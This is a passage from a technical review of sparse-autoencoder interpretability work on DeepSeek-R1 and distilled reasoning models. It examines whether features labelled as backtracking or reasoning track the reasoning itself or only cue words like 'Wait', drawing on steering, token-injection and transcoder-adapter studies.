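### What the databases can answer

The example databases can answer more questions in combination with other public files than they can alone.

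The top examples for a feature labelled "backtracking" in the math autoencoder may all contain "Wait", but R1 can write "Wait" whether or not it has just made a mistake. If the examples come from OpenR1-Math, a reader can look up the full traces and check the step before each "Wait". If only 10 of 50 examples followed a real mistake, "rechecking" would be a better label than "noticing a mistake".

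The reader also needs a baseline, which the same public traces provide. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen uses of "Wait" also follow a mistake, the feature's top examples follow mistakes no more often than the word generally does. If only 2 do, the feature may respond to something beyond the word. This comparison doesn't require running R1, but the reader needs to know enough mathematics to recognise the mistakes.

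The databases are much less useful for finding cases where the feature should have activated but didn't. If R1 writes "Wait" five times per trace, 220,000 traces contain 1.1 million instances. A list of 50 examples doesn't show whether the feature was weakly active or inactive on the rest.

The words that a feature directly promotes can be roughly estimated without running the model. This is done by multiplying the feature's direction, taken from the autoencoder's weights, by R1's output matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The matrix has about 129,000 × 7,168 entries and takes up about 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. A high score for "Wait" would suggest that steering with the feature works partly by inserting the word. A low score would be weaker evidence against this, because the calculation skips the 23 layers after layer 37.

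| Question about a "backtracking" feature | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Which passages activate it most? | the databases |
| Do those passages follow real mistakes? | the databases and the source traces |
| Which words does it directly promote? | the autoencoder's weights and R1's output matrix |
| How often does R1 backtrack without activating it? | R1 up to layer 37 |
| Is it active in novels and emails? | R1 up to layer 37 |
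| Does amplifying it cause backtracking? | all of R1 |

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses three pieces of public data for each feature in its six models: the direction, the tokens that activate the feature most, and an automatic label. Goodfire's release provides the first two for R1. The study's causal experiments also use autoencoders for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B.

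### gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen models

The smaller mixture-of-experts models don't have R1's memory problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one H100, and gpt-oss-20b needs far less. Even so, one arXiv search for each release found no outside studies that use the gpt-oss-20b autoencoders or Qwen-Scope's mixture-of-experts autoencoders. Two searches are weak evidence that no such studies exist, especially for Qwen-Scope, which came out only in May 2026.

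The clearest outside use of Arditi's set is by Neuronpedia, which hosts the autoencoders with a search tool. The tool runs a visitor's sentence through gpt-oss-20b and finds the most active features. A visitor can compare the results for "Wait for the bus here" and "Wait, that can't be right" as a quick first test of a specificity claim. For R1, even this test would require hundreds of gigabytes of memory or custom code.

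There is less evidence that anyone has checked what the gpt-oss-20b features mean. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the label "Numerical and technical data" for feature 96950 at layer 23, but the label is unscored. The extra labels that a user requested at layer 11 contradicted one another.

*RouterInterp*, which predicts expert selection in gpt-oss-20b from autoencoder features, may also have used a public release. It reports results at layer 16, for which Neuronpedia has no autoencoder page. The paper may have used its own autoencoders, or its layer 16 may be Arditi's layer 15, with layers numbered from 1. Either way, its scores are for explanations of experts, so they aren't an independent check of the features' labels.

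*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* cites Qwen-Scope but doesn't use it. The paper trains its own autoencoders on instruction-tuned models instead of base checkpoints, on the grounds that instruction-tuned models are more representative of real-world use. A table compares these autoencoders with Qwen-Scope by training data and by the layers and positions available. The comparison doesn't test whether Qwen-Scope's features mean what their labels suggest.

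Browsing may also be harder for the Qwen mixture-of-experts models than for the dense ones. Neuronpedia's list of models includes all five dense models from Qwen-Scope but neither of the mixture-of-experts models, which are the most relevant to R1. The list isn't complete, since it also leaves out the distilled R1 model whose autoencoders Neuronpedia hosts, so it's unclear whether "Qwen Scope" in the list of releases includes the two mixture-of-experts models.

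### What researchers used instead

Several groups have run experiments on R1, so lack of hardware can't fully explain why its autoencoders have so few visible users. Su and colleagues disabled some of the model's experts, and Wang, Chen and colleagues amplified others. Boppana and colleagues trained probes at every layer of R1-0528 instead, even though seven of the eight authors work at Goodfire, which released the autoencoders.

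Their questions partly explain these choices. An autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't identify which experts to disable, and a single layer can't show where an answer becomes decodable. The autoencoders also became dated quickly, because DeepSeek released R1-0528 about six weeks after Goodfire published them. Nobody has shown how well they reconstruct the newer model's activations.

Researchers do reuse public autoencoders when they can run the model, and distilled models have attracted more work of the kind Goodfire's release was meant to support. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, less than half a percent of what R1 needs. *Resa* used EleutherAI's autoencoders for this model as its default starting point, and *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, a project on the forum LessWrong, used them to look for features active on reasoning-related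 tokens.

Other researchers trained their own autoencoders or used none. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trained autoencoders to find directions for reasoning behaviours. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studied distilled R1 models with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) argues that training an autoencoder for every layer of every model would take too many resources. It starts with a steering method that uses an autoencoder, then derives an approximation for models that don't have one.

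This last paper also comes closest to following up on Goodfire's finding that steering R1 too strongly restores its original behaviour. In a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at an intermediate steering strength, and many answers were meaningless at very high strengths. If the model had returned to its original behaviour, accuracy should have returned to its unsteered level. This result doesn't contradict Goodfire's, because the distilled model is dense, unlike R1, and learned by imitating R1. The searches found no published replication on R1 of either of Goodfire's steering findings.

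## Tests of whether reasoning features track reasoning

A feature that becomes active when a model reconsiders its work may be responding to the reconsidering or only to the word "Wait". Goodfire published no experiment that separates the two in DeepSeek-R1, but researchers have tried to separate them in smaller models. Two groups used the same autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

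### Choosing features by the words around them

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* argues that reasoning features do track reasoning. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the model's 32, using a billion tokens split evenly between chatbot conversations and R1's reasoning traces. It's unclear how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, because the preprint reports 68.5% explained variance and the conference version reports 84.2% at almost the same L0.

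To find reasoning features, the researchers first made a list of reasoning words. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems, looked for words that were much more frequent in the traces, and dropped most of those that are also common in books. From the rest they chose ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then scored every feature with a formula they call ReasonScore:

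$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = p_i\, H_i^{0.7} - q_i$$

Here p_i is feature i's share of the average activity of all features near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it, and q_i is its share everywhere else. H_i is an entropy that measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. It is 0 if all the activity is near one word and 1 if every word gets an equal amount.

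Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all feature activity near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If its activity is even across all ten, it scores 0.4% − 0.1% = 0.3%. If it is active near only two of them, its entropy H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07%. If it is active near "wait" alone, the score is −0.1%. The entropy term therefore screens out features that detect a single word, but not a feature for R1's conversational style, which would be active around most of the ten words and score very well.

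The researchers took the 200 features with the highest scores, read examples of each, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also had GPT-4o label the 46 by how steering with them changed the model's text. The two sets of labels sometimes disagree. For example, the researchers read feature 61104 as uncertainty, while GPT-4o put it in a group for "Semantic Elaboration & Conceptual Depth". Neither label is necessarily wrong, because what activates a feature can differ from what steering with it does, but the disagreement makes a one-word label hard to trust.

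For the steering experiments, the researchers added each feature's direction at twice its maximum observed activation. They tried all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested the best nine, and one feature that shortened the traces, on three benchmarks, and published results for seven of these ten. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, with traces averaging 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens. For five of the seven features, the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the change in average trace length in thousands of tokens:

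| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104, "uncertainty" | +13.4 (−0.4) | +1.8 (−0.3) | +3.0 (−0.4) |
| 4395, "reflection" | +3.4 (+2.3) | +2.2 (+0.2) | +2.0 (+0.6) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1.6) | +1.8 (+0.2) | +4.0 (+0.4) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1.7) | +0.8 (+0.8) | +1.0 (+1.1) |
| 3942 | +3.4 (−1.3) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −3.5 (−1.2) |

The paper's headline gains come from different features. Feature 61104 produced the 13.4-point gain on AIME, feature 4395 the 2.2-point gain on MATH-500, and feature 16441 and one other feature the 4-point gain on GPQA. Feature 61104 also made the traces slightly shorter on every benchmark, which doesn't fit the simple account that amplifying a reasoning feature improves the model's reasoning by making it longer.

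The gains are also small in absolute terms. On AIME, 13.4 points is four problems out of 30. On MATH-500, 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500. The researchers had already used MATH-500 to choose the features, so some of that gain probably reflects a lucky first run. All seven features beat the unsteered model on AIME, even the one that shortens traces. This is weaker evidence than it would be with separate baselines, because a single unlucky baseline would make every feature look good.

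The steering table has no row for random features, so the results don't establish that these features work better than others. The results are moderate evidence that the features influence trace length, since feature 16778 lengthened the traces by 14–21% on all three benchmarks, and weaker evidence that they influence accuracy. They don't show that the features are specific to reasoning, because the researchers selected the features by the words near them.

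The researchers also tested when the features appear in training. They took an autoencoder trained on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and continued its training after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both in turn. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. None of the 46 features was present at first, and none appeared after switching only the model. Switching only the text produced 4% of them, and switching both produced 60% or 51%, depending on the order.

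This is decent evidence that the features depend on both the model and its traces. However, the 46 features came from an autoencoder trained on the reasoning model, with reasoning traces as half of the training text, so the final stage was always the most likely to match. A feature that detects the traces' hesitant style could also follow this pattern, since the first stage lacks both that style and the model's habit of producing it.

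### Three criteria and two tests

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features directly. (This is not the Ma group that studied routers in reinforcement learning.) They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
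- It is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style without changing the logic.

The first criterion is a pattern claim. The other two together amount to a specificity claim.

Ma and colleagues ran the tests on six small dense models from the Gemma and Llama families. One was the distilled R1 model, which they tested with the autoencoder from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. Their reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, a set of hard mathematics problems with traces by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, and from General Inquiry, which covers everyday and scientific questions. For comparison, they used the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 excerpts of at most 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's peak activation in every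 excerpt.

To find candidates, they computed Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If a feature's peak averages 30 in reasoning excerpts and 14 in the others, with a standard deviation of 20 in both, d is 16/20 = 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For the distilled R1 model, the average d of these features was 0.675 on s1K and 0.781 on General Inquiry, so they separate the two kinds of text reasonably well.

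The first test was token injection. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active, then inserted a few into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered excerpts with 500 unaltered ones and classified the feature by the method that had the largest effect.

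| d from injection | Classification | Distilled R1, s1K | Distilled R1, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 46 | 25 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 12 | 14 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 19 | 20 |
| below 0.2 | context-dependent | 23 | 41 |

In the distilled model, 77% of candidate features responded to injected tokens on one dataset and 59% on the other. Across the main experiments, which also covered two Gemma 3 models, the share ranged from 45% to 90%. Appendix runs with other models and other ways of ranking features widen the range to 43% to 96%.

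These totals include small effects. With a threshold of 0.5, the distilled model's shares fall to 58% and 39%. But the small effects are probably real. With 500 excerpts on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature with no true response would rarely reach 0.2 even with eight attempts. Many effects were also much larger. On s1K, the best injection method raised the distilled model's candidates by an average d of 0.899, more than the 0.675 difference between real reasoning text and ordinary text. On General Inquiry, injection raised them by 0.521, less than the 0.781 difference for real reasoning text.

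Averages can exaggerate how closely a few injected words imitate reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with the words injected, and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two figures as parity. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. A minority of very strong activations must account for much of the rise in the mean.

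The second test was for the features that injection didn't explain. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some passages with the activation marked on each token, and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was ordinary text that fit the proposed pattern, and it succeeded if it activated the feature above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a passage that had strongly activated the feature, and it succeeded if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then gave a verdict on the feature.

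Ma and colleagues ran this test on 248 features in their main experiments, and none passed. Forty of the features were from the distilled R1 model, and Gemini gave high-confidence verdicts on 33 of those. None of the 126 further tests in the appendix resulted in a pass either.

The counterexamples are more persuasive than the verdicts because readers can judge them for themselves. Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B was active in solutions to school arithmetic problems that opened with "First, I need to". It was just as active in a passage that opened with "First, I need to wipe the table." When Gemini reworded one of the solutions to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", without changing the arithmetic, the feature was no longer active.

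In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 candidate features on one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 on the other. If the candidates tracked reasoning in general, the two lists should have been similar.

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activity that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. In the distilled R1 model, this averaged 0.57 on s1K and 0.69 on General Inquiry. The General Inquiry candidates were more concentrated but responded less to injected tokens, the opposite of what one would expect. The same happened in Gemma-3-4B at all three layers tested. Concentration partly reflects the vocabulary of the dataset, since 30 tokens cover more of a repetitive text than of a varied one. High concentration could therefore mislead someone looking for word detectors in Goodfire's example databases if the database is made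 entirely of mathematics traces.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain how an autoencoder could learn the cue and miss the reasoning. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

The direction v represents a stable cue, such as the presence of "wait", with strength a. The rest, g, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random and spreads evenly over n other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. The autoencoder has all n + 1 directions exactly, so any loss comes from sparsity alone.

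The theorem covers the older design, which minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total size of the feature strengths. When the directions are at right angles, the best solution reduces every strength by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than λ/2.

Take λ = 0.5b, which makes the cut-off 0.25b. A cue with strength b survives at 0.75b and keeps 56% of its squared size, however large n is. The varied part has the same total size but divides it among n directions, each with a typical strength of b/√n. As n grows, almost all of these fall below the cut-off. The theorem limits the expected squared size that survives to

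$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where φ is the bell curve's density and u is the cut-off measured in typical strengths. An intermediate step in the proof also gives the exact value.

| Directions n | Typical strength | u | Upper limit on what survives | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25b | 1 | 0.48b² | 0.15b² |
| 64 | 0.125b | 2 | 0.05b² | 0.01b² |
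| 144 | 0.083b | 3 | 0.003b² | 0.0004b² |

With 144 directions, the autoencoder keeps more than half of the cue and almost nothing of the varied content.

The theorem shows that sparse autoencoders favour concentrated signals over diffuse ones. The mathematics is sound, but applying it to reasoning assumes that words are the concentrated signal and reasoning the diffuse one, which the theorem doesn't establish. The theorem's model represents everything except the cue as unstructured noise. If a language model had one consistent direction for "I have found a mistake", that direction would also be stable and low-dimensional, so by the theorem the autoencoder should keep it.

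The result also says little about R1's math autoencoder, which keeps a fixed 128 features per token. For that design, Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving fraction of the varied part is at most

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(2\ln(2n) + 2\right)$$

where K is the number of features kept. With K = 128, this exceeds 1 until n reaches about 2,400, so below that it rules nothing out. Even if the varied part filled all 7,168 dimensions of R1's residual stream, the formula would allow the autoencoder to keep up to 38% of it. In practice the varied part has to share the 128 places with everything else on the token, which makes the problem worse than the formula suggests, but the theorem doesn't say by how much.

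### How far the negative result goes

A result of 0 out of 248 could mean that none of the features track reasoning, or that the test would reject almost any feature. Distinguishing these requires a positive control, such as a feature that everyone agrees represents some concept and that passes an equivalent test. Ma and colleagues have none. Gemini proposes the explanation, gets up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, needs only three successes, and gives the final verdict. Still, the activation thresholds are objective, and the paraphrase threshold is demanding because the feature has to stay almost inactive throughout the passage.

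The counterexamples also depend on what counts as reasoning. Gemini wrote "To paint the room effectively, I first needed to prime the walls" as a non-reasoning text, but it describes a plan, and a feature for planning could reasonably be active on it. Some paraphrases also change more than the style. They turn a first-person account of working something out into a finished explanation, where nobody is deciding what to do next, so a feature for making that decision should stop activating. The strict criteria rule out features for reasoning in general, but they might also rule out features for narrower parts of reasoning, such as planning.

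The most serious limit for anyone interested in backtracking is how the researchers chose the candidates. Besides ranking by d, they required each feature to have an AUC of at least 0.6. The AUC is the chance that a random reasoning excerpt activates the feature more than a random ordinary excerpt does, with ties counted as half. Imagine a perfect backtracking detector that is active in 5% of reasoning excerpts, because R1-style traces backtrack only now and then, and in no others. Its AUC is

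$$0.05 + \frac{0.95}{2} = 0.525$$

so the selection would have discarded it. Such a detector would need to be active in at least 20% of the excerpts to qualify. This favours features for things that are present nearly all the time, and in a reasoning trace the style is present nearly all the time.

The length of the excerpts has a similar effect. According to the appendix, the researchers truncated the texts to 64 tokens, about 1% of an average R1 mathematics trace. An excerpt that short can't contain both a mistake and its discovery unless they are close together. If the researchers kept the beginning of each trace, the candidates would mostly be features that activate on openings. That would fit the phrases that repeatedly appeared as triggers, such as "Let's break down", "I need to figure out" and "The problem asks".

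Token injection needs a better control too. Ma and colleagues compared altered text only with untouched text, though it would have been easy to also test text with three random words inserted. In the one configuration where they report which injection method worked best, inserting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features. Activations near the start of a text are often unusual, so part of the response might come from inserting anything there rather than from the particular words. This probably doesn't explain most of the results, since the other counterexamples also show features responding to specific phrases.

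Sampling also leaves some room for exceptions. In the distilled model, the researchers tested 20 of the 41 context-dependent features from General Inquiry, and all 20 failed. That result would not be very surprising even if up to four of the 41 were genuine. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They leave open whether features can mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, and whether reasoning is distributed over many features.

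They also selected their own features from the autoencoder used in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* instead of testing that paper's 46, so the two sets may overlap only partly. Their results still undermine the inference that a feature active on reasoning text is a reasoning feature, and that inference is even weaker when the selection starts from a list of words.

The steering experiment adds little evidence. It amplified the top three features of one layer of Gemma-3-12B, using the same formula and strength as the earlier paper.

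| Benchmark | Unsteered | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract describes these changes as minimal. Random guessing on GPQA's four options would score 25%, so feature 1053 probably damaged the output so much that the model often failed to give a valid answer. These features clearly influence the model, but the experiment tested only one strength and included no random directions for comparison, so it can't show whether the influence has anything to do with reasoning.

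### Removing the hesitation

Neither study deletes a feature to find out whether the model needs it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the computation claim this way in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They used another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from.

A transcoder adapter is a small sparse network that learns what fine-tuning changed. At each layer, Hu and colleagues took the feed-forward network from before the fine-tuning, froze it, and trained an adapter T alongside it so that

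$$\text{FF}_{\text{before}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{FF}_{\text{after}}(x)$$

The rest of the model, including its attention blocks, came from the reasoning version. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 adapter features, about 229,000 in total, and around 39 were active across the whole model on a typical token. The combined model wrote traces as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Without the adapters, it showed little sign of reasoning, so the new behaviour must depend heavily on changes to the feed-forward networks.

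A language model judge classified 7,000 of the adapter features and assigned only 8.6% to reasoning behaviour. About 48% resembled features found in any language model, and 37% concerned technical subjects. The researchers call these counts a rough proxy, but the counts suggest that much of what fine-tuning changed has no obvious connection with words like "wait".

The researchers then studied why the model produces hesitation words such as "Wait". In one example, the model had reached the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". They traced nearly all of the adapter features' contribution to this prediction to features that promote words like "wait" and features active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no meaningful contribution from the token "70", and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Examples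 from other situations gave similar results.

In a broader test, Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that respond to the prompt's formatting, together 2.4% of all adapter features. Deleting them reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Adding only these features to the model without adapters raised its use of "wait" from nearly zero to 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Adding or deleting 50,000 random features had smaller effects, and the steering studies lack this kind of control.

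Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AMC23 (a school mathematics competition), although responses were less than half as long. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features in the real distilled model also shortened responses and slightly reduced accuracy.

This is evidence against the strong version of the computation claim, that the model gets its answers right by hesitating, because it did as well on most of these problems without hesitating. But reconsidering may still matter on a few problems without changing the average much. Those are likely to be the hard ones, where accuracy did fall.

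The word-banning experiment in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* seems to show the opposite. It stopped the distilled Llama model from writing any of the ten reasoning words in its trace. Accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, from 93.2% to 86.6% on MATH-500 and from 50.0% to 41.9% on GPQA. Banning ten randomly chosen words instead gave average accuracies of 48.6%, 89.4% and 48.5%, respectively.

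The difference between the two interventions may explain the conflicting results. A ban leaves the model's tendency to write "Wait" in place and forces it to write something less likely, while deleting the features removes much of the tendency. The list of banned words also includes "therefore" and "let me", which the model uses to move through ordinary reasoning steps. Both experiments found the largest loss on AIME. Reconsidering probably helps both models on the hardest problems, and the ban probably does some additional damage.

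The adapters describe only what fine-tuning changed in the feed-forward networks and treat everything the earlier model could already do as background. If that model could already detect errors, and the hesitation features read from that mechanism, no adapter feature would represent the detection. Hu and colleagues find that the hesitation features rely mainly on representations from before the fine-tuning. This agrees with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in a base model.

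### From small dense models to DeepSeek-R1

The warning about selection applies almost unchanged to DeepSeek-R1, because the distilled models learned their phrases from R1's own traces and the same words could mislead a researcher. A Goodfire feature label based on top examples is at least as vulnerable to this problem as the features Ma and colleagues tested, because Ma and colleagues did compare reasoning with ordinary text.

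The results from small dense models give no sound way to estimate what share of candidate features would respond to injected tokens in a model with 671 billion parameters, routed experts and a different kind of autoencoder. Even among the small models, that share ranges from 43% to 96%. The average effect of injection on s1K also differs widely between two models from the same company, with a d of about 0.3 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.4 or more in Gemma-3-4B.

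The finding that hesitation happens without visible checking is the riskiest to apply to R1. The distilled models learned to write "Wait" by imitating R1, and a model can learn to imitate a word without learning the process that prompted it. R1 went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which could have trained it to write "Wait" when something is wrong. Hu and colleagues list their model's small size and its training by imitation among their limitations.

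Their broader finding about feed-forward networks has some support in R1 itself. Klagges and colleagues built a hybrid that took only its routed experts from R1 and its attention blocks from another model, and it gained much of R1's reasoning performance. Hu and colleagues combined a reasoning model's attention with the earlier feed-forward networks and lost most of the reasoning. The two experiments suggest that feed-forward weights are a good place to look for reasoning in both kinds of model.

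Token injection could settle part of the question for R1's layer 37 features directly. For each feature, Goodfire's databases already supply the tokens to inject. The rest requires running R1 only up to layer 37. With eight methods and 500 excerpts of 64 tokens, one feature needs

$$8 \times 500 \times 64 = 256{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

and 100 features need 25.6 million. At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking on one eight-GPU machine, this would take about half an hour. At an unoptimised 100 tokens per second it would take about three days. Excerpts of 1,024 tokens, which would leave room for a mistake and its correction, would multiply either figure by 16.

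Three changes to the original procedure would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to insert the tokens well into the text, because R1's activations are unusually strong near the start of a trace. The second is to add a control with random tokens of similar frequency. The third is to judge features by how strongly they respond, for example by whether they reach half their maximum activation, because weak activations in R1's math autoencoder may be filler.

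A feature that responds to injected tokens might still respond to mistakes as well. To find out, a researcher could take passages from R1's public mathematics traces and vary the mistake and the word independently. The strengths in this table are invented:

| Passage | Word detector | Mistake detector | Feature that tracks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake, then "Wait" | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mistake, then a correction without "Wait" | 0 | 8 | 4 |
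| No mistake, then "Wait" | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top examples come almost entirely from the first row, where all three features look the same. The second and third rows distinguish them. Examples for the third row are easy to find because R1 often rechecks steps that were right, but the second row is harder because R1 usually signals a correction in the text. A researcher could delete the "Wait" from a real passage, but would then be measuring R1 on text it might not have written. Unedited passages avoid this problem because, apart from rounding, R1 has the same activations when it reads its own trace with the original prompt as when it generated that trace. Searching the 220,000 problems in OpenR1-Math for natural cases would therefore be worthwhile before editing any passages.
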